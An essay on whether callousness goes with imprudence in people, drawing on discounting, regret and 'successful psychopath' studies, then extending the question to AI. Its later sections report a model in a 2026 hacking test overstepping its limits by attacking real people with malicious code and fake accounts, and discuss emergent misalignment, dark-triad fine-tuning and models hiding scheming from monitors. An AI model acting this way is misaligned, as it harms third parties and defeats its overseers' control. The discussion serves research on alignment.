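In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known argument connecting prudence with concern for others. Suppose a woman will be in Rome in six weeks and will need to speak Italian there. Nagel thinks this gives her a reason to start learning now, whether or not she feels like it. If she sees no reason to, she is treating the present as more real than other times. He thinks an egoist similarly treats himself as more real than other people, when he is only one person among many.

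An egoist can answer, like Sidgwick, that the woman who buys the textbook is the same woman who will get off the plane, while the landlord will never be his tenant. Even if Nagel is right about what people have reason to do, someone could ignore one kind of reason and not the other. For example, a miser may save for his old age and give nothing away, and a nurse may look after everyone except herself.

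Kennett and Matthews, and separately Levy, instead make the psychological claim that people with psychopathy are bad at "mental time travel", or imagining oneself in past or future situations. Kennett and Matthews think this helps explain why such people can't organise their lives over many years or respond to moral claims. Levy argues that a person's life gets much of its value from plans and memories, so someone who can barely imagine his own future can't fully understand what he takes from a person he kills or cripples.

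There is some evidence that imagining the future makes people more patient. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 35 people with a substance use disorder, about half of whom had been in prison. When they pictured themselves in future situations, they became more willing to wait for a larger reward. But people may not need to be able to imagine their future to be patient. In 2012 Kwan and colleagues reported on K.C., a man with brain damage who couldn't imagine his own future but still chose between sooner and later sums of money much as other people do.

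If callousness and imprudence have a common source, callous people should care less about their own future even when they aren't otherwise reckless. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people prefer to have things sooner.

### Steep discounting and changing one's mind

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year. Psychologists call this delay discounting, and they often describe it with the formula

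V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount of money, D is the delay, V is what the money is worth to the person now, and k is how steeply he discounts. A curve of this shape is called hyperbolic. Suppose that k is 1 per day and the person can have either $60 on day 10 or $100 on day 12. Judged today, the $60 is worth 60/11, or about $5.50, and the $100 is worth 100/13, or about $7.70, so he plans to wait for the $100. When day 10 comes, the $60 is worth its full value and the $100 is worth only 100/3, or about $33. He takes the $60. (Real people are far more patient than this. With k at 1 per day, $100 due in a year would be worth 27 cents.)

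An exponential discounter takes off the same proportion for every day of delay. Here are both kinds of person, where the exponential discounter halves the value of money for each day he has to wait:

| Judged on | Hyperbolic: $60 on day 10 | Hyperbolic: $100 on day 12 | Exponential: $60 on day 10 | Exponential: $100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | $5.45 | $7.69 | $0.06 | $0.02 |
| Day 8 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $15.00 | $6.25 |
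| Day 10 | $60.00 | $33.33 | $60.00 | $25.00 |

The exponential discounter is extremely impatient, but he always prefers the $60. The hyperbolic discounter changes his mind after day 8, even though he has learned nothing new about the money.

A dealer could exploit the hyperbolic discounter. Suppose the discounter holds a claim to the $60. Today he will pay $2 to exchange it for a claim to the $100, because $7.69 minus $2 is still more than $5.45. On day 10 the dealer offers him $40 in cash for the $100 claim, and he accepts, because the claim is now worth only $33 to him. He ends up with $38, when he could have had $60 by refusing both offers. The exponential discounter would turn down the first offer.

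So steep discounting is imprudent but not necessarily incoherent, and it can even be sensible. If a man thinks there is a 50% chance each day that his debtor will disappear, he should halve the debt's value for each day of delay, even if he cares about all his future days equally. People who grew up with broken promises may have good reason to take what they can get now.

It is harder to say whether the hyperbolic discounter is irrational. His preferences are consistent on any given day, and people are allowed to change their minds. But if he can predict today that he will give in on day 10, wants to prevent it, and turns down a free way to lock in the $100, he fails to take a means to his own end, which almost anyone would consider instrumentally irrational.

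### Whether callous people are impatient

People with criminal convictions tend to be impatient. Sebalo and colleagues reviewed studies of how they discount future rewards, and seven of the nine that compared them with people without convictions found a clear difference. In a New Zealand study, people outside prison on average valued $2,520 in a year's time the same as $1,000 now, while prisoners wanted $8,183. In the formula, k is about 1.5 per year for the first group and 7.2 for the prisoners.

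In a British study that followed 411 men, researchers asked them at 18 whether they would rather have £10 now than £20 in a year, and asked similar questions at 32 and 48. Those who wanted the money now had somewhat more convictions by 56, even after the researchers allowed for IQ, family income and other differences.

The results for psychopathy are much less clear. In one experiment, 53 prisoners could have a small amount of Coca-Cola, chocolate, cigarettes or pens at once, or more of it after six hours, two days or a week. In a table in their review, Sebalo and colleagues report that the primary psychopaths chose the longest delay more often than the other men did, but in the text they seem to say that this group preferred shorter delays, so the review leaves the result unclear.

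In another experiment, with 158 prisoners, one button was available immediately and paid 5 cents on 40% of presses. The other paid on 80% of presses, but the men had to wait ten seconds to use it. Psychopathic men with low anxiety chose the quick button less often than other men with low anxiety. This doesn't look like an inability to wait, but a ten-second delay doesn't test concern for the distant future, and Sebalo and colleagues rated the study as poor.

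The gambling task that De Brito and colleagues gave violent offenders also tested impatience. The possible bets appeared one after another, sometimes from small to large and sometimes from large to small, so a man who couldn't wait would take an early bet in both orders. The offenders with psychopathy did this no more than the offenders without it or men with no convictions.

In some data, people with more psychopathic traits discount future rewards more steeply. *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* reports modest links between discounting and all four facets, including the affective one, which covers callousness. But discounting stood out as a main component of impulsivity only for the interpersonal facet, which covers charm and manipulation. This is surprising if callousness and imprudence have the same source.

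Studies of young people can separate callousness from bad behaviour more easily, because some children are callous without being in serious trouble. Fanti, Kimonis and colleagues (2016) chose 85 children, aged about 11 on average, from a group of 1,200. Children with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking, thought less about the future whether or not they were callous. Callous children without conduct disorder made less risky decisions. This is the best evidence here against a common source, although the sample is small and children of that age have had little opportunity to do serious damage to their own lives.

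White and colleagues found in 2014 that adolescents with conduct disorder discount future rewards steeply. Blair, Bashford-Largo and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Discounting Impulsivity and Its Association with Conduct Disorder and Irritability*, found the same among 195 adolescents, but those with other psychiatric problems also discounted steeply. They connect steep discounting with irritability, which is very different from cold indifference.

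The studies suggest that impatience is linked to crime and conduct problems more than to callousness. They provide almost no evidence about inconsistency. Sebalo and colleagues report how steeply people discount future rewards, but not how often they reverse their choices. To detect a reversal, a researcher has to offer the same pair of rewards both when they are soon and when they are far off, and most of the tests offer only a choice between a reward now and a larger one later.

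### Brain scans without impatient choices

Hosking, Kastman and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy*, scanned prisoners while they chose between sums of money available sooner or later. In men with higher psychopathy scores, the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, responded more strongly to how much they valued an option. It was also more weakly connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area damaged in Damasio's patient Elliot. Men with a weaker connection had more convictions.

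The researchers used a mobile scanner to scan 49 men at two Wisconsin prisons, according to Harvard Gazette's *When brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017). Joshua Buckholtz, the study's senior author, said the prefrontal area matters for mental time travel. He thinks it normally adjusts the reward system's response to reflect later consequences, and that without this adjustment people with psychopathy may overvalue immediate rewards.

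These men did not choose immediate rewards more often, though they should have if they overvalued them. Sebalo and colleagues report that discount rates in this study had no direct association with either psychopathy or convictions. The proposed explanation is plausible, and close to what Kennett and Matthews would predict, but a stronger brain response that doesn't change anyone's choices is weak evidence of imprudence. The men may have reached normal choices in an unusual way, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference in behaviour.

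It is also unclear which traits are involved. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* attributes Hosking's findings mainly to the interpersonal and affective traits, but describes other studies that link unusual reward-system activity to impulsive and antisocial traits.

Hosking and colleagues' task could have tested for inconsistency, because the sooner reward was sometimes available at once and sometimes two or four weeks away. A man who takes $20 now over $25 in two weeks, but prefers $25 in four weeks to $20 in two, has reversed his preference. The data would be worth checking for such reversals.

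### How quickly concern for others falls away

Researchers have also adapted the discounting formula to measure concern for other people. This version, called "social discounting", replaces the delay D with social distance N, which runs from 1 for the person closest to you to 100 for a near-stranger. In *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) gave a social discounting test to 288 American adults with very high scores on a triarchic questionnaire and 427 others.

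Participants named real people they knew at seven social distances. For each person, they made nine choices, with imaginary money, between keeping a sum for themselves and splitting $150 equally with that person. Someone who splits the $150 instead of keeping $155, for example, gives up $80 so that the other person can have $75.

The high scorers' generosity fell much more steeply with distance (a difference of 0.91 standard deviations in the discount rate). Of the three triarchic traits, only meanness predicted the rate when the researchers considered all three together. The averages in the study's supplement, *Severity of Psychopathy in a Community-Recruited Sample is Indexed by Increased Social Discounting*, allow a rough estimate of how much a typical person in each group would give up for someone else to get $75:

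| Recipient | Comparison group | High-psychopathy group |
|---|---|---|
| Closest person (N = 1) | $81 | $64 |
| Tenth closest (N = 10) | $52 | $19 |
| Near-stranger (N = 100) | $11 | $2 |

Dividing these amounts by 75 gives w, the weight that a person puts on someone else's payoff. For the typical high scorer, w is about 0.85 for the closest person, 0.25 for the tenth closest and 0.03 for a near-stranger. If we can believe their answers about hypothetical money, even people with extreme scores usually seem to care quite a lot about one or two people and hardly at all about the rest.

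This test does not directly measure how people treat their own future. But meanness predicts indifference to others much more clearly than callousness predicts impatience, which counts somewhat against the idea that indifference and impatience have a common source. Researchers could learn more by giving both discounting tests to the same people. If they do have a common source, those who discount distant people most steeply should also discount distant years most steeply, even among people who are equally reckless.

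Low concern for others may account for some of the high scorers' antisocial behaviour, as Nero and colleagues suggest, but social discounting explained only about 4% of the difference between the groups. When the researchers treated psychopathy as a matter of degree, social discounting did not reliably explain any of the difference.

### Regret that comes too late

A person can care about his future and still be bad at predicting how he will feel about it. Baskin-Sommers, Stuppy-Sullivan and Buckholtz (2016) tested this in *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making*. Their participants were 62 men, according to ScienceBlog's *Psychopaths can regret bad decisions — but don't learn from them*. The men gambled on wheels and could learn that the other choice would have been better.

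The more psychopathic men felt at least as bad as the others when this happened, but they didn't choose in a way that would spare them the feeling. Arielle Baskin-Sommers told Vice that they tended to pick a riskier wheel where most people should pick a safer one. In Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017), Buckholtz calls the problem "almost like a blindness to future regret". He explains that men who took less account of future regret had been in prison more often, while how bad they felt afterwards didn't predict this.

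This is regret over one's own losses, so it doesn't show that the men would be sorry for hurting anyone. A landlord may bitterly regret a lawsuit without caring about the tenant. But the men did mind their losses, which counts against defending the rationality of people with psychopathy by saying that they keep making mistakes that hurt them because they don't mind what they lose.

They might have ignored future regret for any of three reasons:

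- They didn't foresee it. Then they had a false belief about their own feelings, like someone who always orders too much food when hungry, and Hume would say that the fault lay in the belief.
- They foresaw it and didn't care yet. Then they were imprudent, and rather like Parfit's man who ignores Tuesday's agony until Tuesday.
- They foresaw it, cared about it more than about the possible winnings, and took the risky wheel anyway. Only this would be clearly incoherent.

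Buckholtz's talk of blindness suggests the first, but we can't tell from the choices alone. It would help to ask the men before each spin how they would feel about losing.

Ignoring regret can also be reasonable. Suppose a bet gives an even chance of winning $30 or losing $10. Someone who wants to make money should usually take it, though he will regret it half the time. A person who avoids every choice he might regret will turn down many good bets, so ignoring regret is a mistake only if the regret is bad enough to outweigh the extra money.

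### Prison, money and promotion

If callous people can look after themselves, some of them should have good lives by ordinary standards. Researchers who study "successful psychopaths" look for such people but disagree on what counts as success. Staying out of prison is a low standard, since most people manage it, and becoming a chief executive is a very high one.

Leistico and colleagues' 2008 review of studies using Hare's measures found, as one would expect, that Factor 2 was more strongly related to antisocial conduct, including reoffending, than Factor 1. This is partly because Factor 2 counts past misconduct, which predicts future misconduct well in anybody.

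Nero and colleagues give a rare view of people who mostly aren't in institutions. Here is how the two groups compared:

| | Comparison group | High-psychopathy group |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 32 |
| College or graduate degree | 69% | 42% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 24% | 30% |
| Admitted committing a crime | 42% | 86% |
| Convicted of a crime | 17% | 32% |

The difference in household income wasn't statistically significant, which is surprising because the high scorers were younger and had less education. But household income includes what parents and partners earn, and a parasitic lifestyle is one item on Hare's checklist. When the researchers excluded people whose scores fell outside the range for the group they were recruited for, the income difference became significant, but the supplement is inconsistent about which group was richer.

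Two-thirds of the high scorers had no convictions, although most admitted to crimes. Among those who had committed at least one crime, 37% of the high scorers had a conviction, compared with 41% of the other group. The high scorers may have been no worse at avoiding the police, but the table doesn't show how many crimes each person committed, and some of the answers can't be right. For example, five people in the comparison group reported being convicted of rape, but only four reported being charged with it.

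Landay, Harms and Credé pooled 92 samples on psychopathy and leadership in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019). People with more psychopathic tendencies were very slightly more likely to become leaders and very slightly less effective as leaders. In 2018 ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner judged the personalities of 101 hedge fund managers from their behaviour in recorded interviews. The managers who seemed more psychopathic earned lower returns over ten years.

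These results are a reason not to hire a psychopath, but they are weaker evidence about whether psychopaths serve their own interests. Fund managers earn fees on other people's money, so one who charms investors into staying with a mediocre fund may do very well for himself. So may a bad boss who gets promoted before anyone notices the damage. To find out whether the managers served their own interests, researchers would have to look at what they earned, how long they kept their jobs and whether they were satisfied with their lives.

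### Why prisons and boardrooms both mislead

Suppose that of 1,000 callous people, 200 are careful and 800 are reckless, and that 5% of the careful ones and 40% of the reckless ones go to prison, while 10% of the careful ones and 1% of the reckless ones become executives. A researcher who studies the prisoners will find 10 careful people and 320 reckless ones, and may conclude that callous people can't plan. Another who studies the executives will find 20 careful people and 8 reckless ones, and may conclude that callousness goes with self-control. Both samples come from the same population, in which a fifth are careful.

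(These numbers are invented, but any group chosen for failure or success will have a similar problem.)

Prison can also affect how people think and plan, so it is hard to tell whether the patterns seen in prisoners were there before they were imprisoned. Nero and colleagues point out that studies of successful psychopaths tend to be small. Students also rarely have extreme psychopathy scores.

Nero and colleagues avoided some of these problems by recruiting through a website about psychopathy. Visitors who scored in the top 5% on a questionnaire could volunteer for research. But someone who looks up psychopathy, takes the test and leaves his contact details is probably unusual. He may be worried about himself or proud of his score. The researchers invited 1,242 people, and 464 confirmed their interest. Trained interviewers later assessed 44 of the high scorers with a short version of Hare's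 checklist. Their average score was 14.3 out of 24, below the cut-off of 18 that clinicians have used. Many of the high scorers may therefore be mean and impulsive people who wouldn't get a diagnosis.

### When a ruined life is evidence of irrationality

A man can end up poor, friendless and in prison without having reasoned badly. He may have taken a good risk and been unlucky, or had no good options. He may have wanted excitement more than a long career, and got it. Success is just as hard to interpret, since a careless man with a rich father may never suffer for anything he does.

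These excuses become less convincing if a man fails in the same way ten times and hates the result each time. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues' results suggest that some highly psychopathic men do hate the result. Even so, he may have mispredicted his own feelings each time, which would make him a poor judge of himself without making his intentions inconsistent.

Savings would make a better test than prison records. Imagine a released prisoner who says in January that he wants a deposit for a flat by June more than anything he could buy before then. He admits he spends his wages every Friday and will keep doing so unless something stops him. His bank offers him a free account he can't draw on until June, and he has enough other money for emergencies. If he still wants the flat, believes he needs the account to get it, and doesn't open it, he is instrumentally irrational. If he opens it, he is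 managing his weakness about as sensibly as anyone could, however little he cares about other people.

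## Whether the human evidence carries over to artificial agents

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have their own version of the rational psychopath, a machine that is very good at achieving its goals and gives no weight to what happens to people. They disagree about whether such a machine is possible and whether engineers are likely to build one.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument that an artificial agent could be rational but callous is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he roughly means skill at finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine might therefore have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its only final goal.

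Bostrom's thesis resembles Hume's claim that reason doesn't choose anyone's ultimate ends, but it requires less. Even if Parfit is right that a callous agent ignores a real reason, the thesis would still be true as long as a brilliant planner could ignore that reason. Some beliefs may be able to motivate an agent by themselves, but the agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh them, or never acquire those beliefs because they don't help with its plans. Smith's earlier claim that fully rational agents would want the same things would refute the thesis only if high intelligence made an agent fully rational in his sense.

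In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) writes that a moral argument against the orthogonality thesis would need three things to be true: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they are, he adds, we might not be safe. If the true morality were only to maximise pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

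### Whether an intelligent machine would rethink its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything, use "intelligence" in two senses. These people mean general intelligence, which includes everything a human mind can do, when they predict that such a machine would escape human control, but only the ability to find means to a given goal when they say that intelligence can go with any goal. A chess computer has this second ability, but it knows nothing beyond the board and is not dangerous. A machine with general intelligence could do what people do, and people sometimes examine their goals on ethical grounds and change them, as someone brought up to count grains of sand might do after deciding that it was a waste of a life.

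Häggström replies that a machine could be perfectly able to reconsider its goal and still have no reason to give it up. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible asks itself whether protecting ecosystems would be a better aim:

1. To answer, it needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
2. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
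3. Switching to ecosystems would normally lead to fewer paperclips.
4. So it keeps its goal.

An artificial agent may sometimes have reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maker starts to care about ecosystems instead, and offers a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then rewrite its goal for the sake of paperclips, much as a selfish agent might take a pill that made it kind to get a better job. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this against a strong form of the thesis, on which almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases don't affect the weak form, on which each combination need only be possible in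 some environment.

Häggström's main argument resembles Williams's view that people can deliberate only from motives they already have. Müller and Cannon are right that people change their goals, but most people have many goals and use some to criticise others. The sand-counter, for example, might also want friends. Häggström's argument therefore works best for a machine with one precise goal. Häggström concedes that the argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that such goals can be stable. A machine that acquired a mixture of goals in training might be more able to change them, for better or worse.

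*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic for a different reason. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so intelligence and values develop together in living things. But those values needn't be kind, since a crocodile learns what matters to crocodiles. Engineers also don't have to copy evolution when they build artificial agents.

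*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a better complaint, that people go from saying a hostile machine is possible to assuming it is likely. Bostrom's examples show that an artificial mind needn't care about anyone, but we can't infer from them what the machines that companies actually build will care about.

### Byrnes on search and imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that callous machines are likely. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, his argument runs roughly like this:

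1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, couldn't do so by acting at random. It must have some way of finding actions that work.
2. Only two ways work in practice. One is to want certain results and search for actions that bring them about. The other is to imitate skilled humans.
3. Systems that search are ruthless by default, because they use any means that achieves the goal.
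4. Systems that imitate aren't, because most of the humans they imitate aren't ruthless. Today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way.
5. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what humans already know, and a superintelligence would have to go far beyond it.
6. So a superintelligence will get its power from search, and it will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent this.

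The third step also applies to goals that sound harmless. If engineers tell a system that human happiness is good, a powerful search may find that forcibly drugging people is the surest way to achieve it. If they penalise lying, the system may learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes points out that people who built such systems before language models became dominant found them ruthless unless programmers took special care.

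By "sociopath" he means something that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its goals and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He is predicting behaviour, not diagnosing a disorder. Some criteria for psychopathy, such as juvenile delinquency and several short marriages, can't apply to a machine, and the one he describes would plan much too well to score high on impulsivity. It is close to a rational psychopath and very unlike most of the prisoners in psychologists' studies.

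Byrnes writes much of his post as a conversation with a fictional optimist. The optimist reasonably argues that almost no mind we have met, human or artificial, is a ruthless sociopath, so it seems strange to expect the next one to be. Byrnes agrees that ruthlessness is a very specific thing to predict, but he replies that different AI systems can work in completely different ways, and that we may learn little about systems that search from language models.

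Human beings are the best evidence for optimism about artificial agents. By Byrnes's own account, people invented science and industry by searching for what works, yet most of them care about somebody, so the two can go together. He answers that evolution gave humans social instincts and that nobody knows how to build an equivalent into a machine, though he thinks a solution probably exists. His conclusion is therefore less dramatic than his title, and the disagreement is about whether engineers will find that solution in time.

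### Whether a machine could imitate how people learn

In the comments, several readers disputed the fifth step. One asked why a machine that imitates what people know might not also imitate how they learn. Humans invented writing without anyone to copy, so a good enough imitation of a human should be able to invent things too. It might also inherit the social instincts that keep human inventors from being ruthless.

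Byrnes replies that if a language model read the diaries of 1,000 people who spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, he thinks it would learn the subject and all the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody had invented yet. He also imagines sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, he argues, that test would gradually outweigh everything they had learned from human writing, including the niceness.

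Another commenter thought this last part didn't follow, because developers could keep training a model's character while it learned new things, and the model could interpret new experiences through the values it already had, as people do. A woman who spends twenty years learning to win lawsuits doesn't necessarily stop loving her children. Byrnes worries that this comparison is misleading, because the woman's instincts stay in place while she learns, but the model's good character might not.

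I think this objection seriously weakens the claim that ruthlessness is the default, though it doesn't show that machines will be kind. Original discoveries by language models can't settle the matter by themselves, because developers now train these models partly by trial and error, and Byrnes could credit the discoveries to that part of the training. He says he would definitely feel confused if a company trained a model only by rewarding success, without any human text, and got something that wasn't psychopathic.

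A third commenter questioned whether ruthlessness benefits the ruthless person. The commenter argued that someone who exploited his friends whenever he could get away with it would end up with few close friends, because people are good at reading each other. Developers can inspect a machine far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a friend. The argument is much like Gauthier's about translucent people, and it has the same weakness with skilled deceivers. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to work out when humans are watching. He also warns that if developers punish a machine for signs of scheming, they may only train it to hide those signs.

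### How language models pick up a bad character

A language model learns from human writing, so it might acquire personality traits in the same groups in which they usually occur in people. There is good evidence that something like this happens with bad behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. The effect didn't appear in a model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

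Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later in 2025, Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to a "bad persona", and narrow training of this kind can activate them. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. Plausibly, the model has learned from human writing what sort of character secretly sabotages other people's work, and the narrow training leads it to act like that character in other situations too. But no one can undo a person's callousness that easily, so the model seems to have something more like a role than a personality disorder.

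Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to produce psychopathic traits in models. The dark triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (cynical, strategic manipulation). They took personality questionnaires written for humans and trained models to give the answers that scored highest on a trait. They also trained models to give the opposite answers. The Machiavellianism training set had only 36 items. The psychopathy set had 64, or 44 for OpenAI's models, because 20 items broke the company's rules. They trained eight versions of each of seven models, 56 in all, and tested each version five times on questions that weren't in the training sets.

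The table compares the original models with two of the trained versions. The "harm with no excuse" row covers dilemmas in which the harmful act is wrong whether one judges by rules or by results.

| Measure | Original | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Understanding others' feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.63 |
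| Not enjoying others' pain (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 | 2.39 |
| Accepts harm with no excuse | 22% | 50% | 54% |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Selfish lies told, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

The models trained on psychopathy scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy, and the models trained on Machiavellianism scored higher on psychopathy than they did. Lulla and colleagues think their models closely mirror antisocial people, but the models may be closer to the psychopaths in films, who are cold, scheming and good at reading others. The models trained on psychopathy rated themselves slightly higher on understanding feelings than the original models rated themselves, while people with psychopathic traits do slightly worse than others on tests of this ability. This comparison is only suggestive, because it sets the models' self-ratings against people's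 test scores.

All of these measures depend on a model's self-reports or its choices in a short written scenario. The researchers also gave 318 people (277 with complete data) two gambling and risk-taking tasks and a strategy game about seizing control of resources. They didn't give these to the models because they require many rounds of feedback, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether a callous model plans badly or takes foolish risks. In the human data, the statistical model that best predicted psychopathy scores used only age, gender and two measures of empathy, and adding performance on the gambling and risk-taking tasks didn't improve the prediction.

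### A model that attacked real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but left it connected to the internet, with some of its usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unapproved actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

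*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. According to the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether an attack would be harmful. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Yet in many of the situations in which the model attacked, it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

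Despite the resemblance, this may not fit the slogan that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The researchers asked the question in one set of runs and let the model continue in another, so the model may never have considered the harm in the runs that ended in an attack. It also often argued, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated, and an agent that simply didn't care about people wouldn't need to persuade itself of this.

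The model's mistakes all favored the conclusion that its targets weren't real. In a person, we would call this motivated reasoning, and it would count against calling him a rational psychopath, because his beliefs wouldn't fit his evidence. A cunning agent might write such excuses to mislead anyone monitoring it, but the researchers warn that a model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish what caused its actions. The suspicion that everything is a simulation is also sometimes reasonable, since Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude had wrongly been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

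How often this happens depends on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) that when Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar inconsistencies and bad excuses in models from other companies. All of this evidence comes from hacking tests, and models may behave differently in other settings.

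### Whether a callous machine would be incompetent

A callous machine that planned badly would probably fail before it did much damage, but the human evidence gives little reason to expect callousness to cause bad planning. Most of the planning problems in psychopathy go with recklessness. Callousness does have some connection with weak learning from punishment, but if Blair is right, that comes from the amygdala, which a machine doesn't have. A machine also lacks the genes or unhappy childhood that might make a person both callous and reckless.

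Companies also choose their models for competence. If a developer releases only models that can finish a week-long task, it will reject most of the reckless ones, so any callous models that reach the public will mostly be careful. Like callous executives, these models would be weak evidence about callous agents in general, but they are the ones we would have to deal with.

A callous model might also be somewhat incompetent, because training on human writing could teach it callousness and recklessness together. Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce other kinds. But human writing includes both reckless psychopaths, such as Hare's beer robber, and the cold masterminds of films, and a model could learn to act like either.

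Researchers could test whether the human evidence carries over by changing Lulla and colleagues' experiment. The psychopathy questionnaire they used includes items about impulsive living and crime as well as callousness, so a model trained on all of it might act recklessly just because it was trained on reckless answers. A better experiment would train some models only on the callous items, some only on the reckless ones, and some on an equal number of neutral questions, in case fine-tuning itself makes models perform worse. All of them could then play Newman's card game, bet at known odds, and play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. If the callous models did worse than the neutral ones, that would suggest callousness brings recklessness with it.

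Researchers could check whether human writing was responsible by repeating the test with simpler agents that had never read any and learned only from rewards in a game. Some would get points only for their own success, and others for their partners' success too. If callousness was associated with bad planning in the language models but not in these agents, human writing would be the most likely cause. If the association appeared in both, there might be a deeper connection between caring about others and thinking well, as Kennett and Litton suspect.

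A different experiment could help explain the attacks on real people. Researchers could tell a model that its target is real in two kinds of task. In the first, this would matter only to the target. In the second, the model would need the information to succeed, for example because a real person might take hours to answer a message that a simulated one would answer at once. A model that really believed everything was simulated should ignore the information in both tasks. If it planned around the person's slow replies but still attacked as often as before, it would be using the fact that the person was real while giving no weight to what happened to them.
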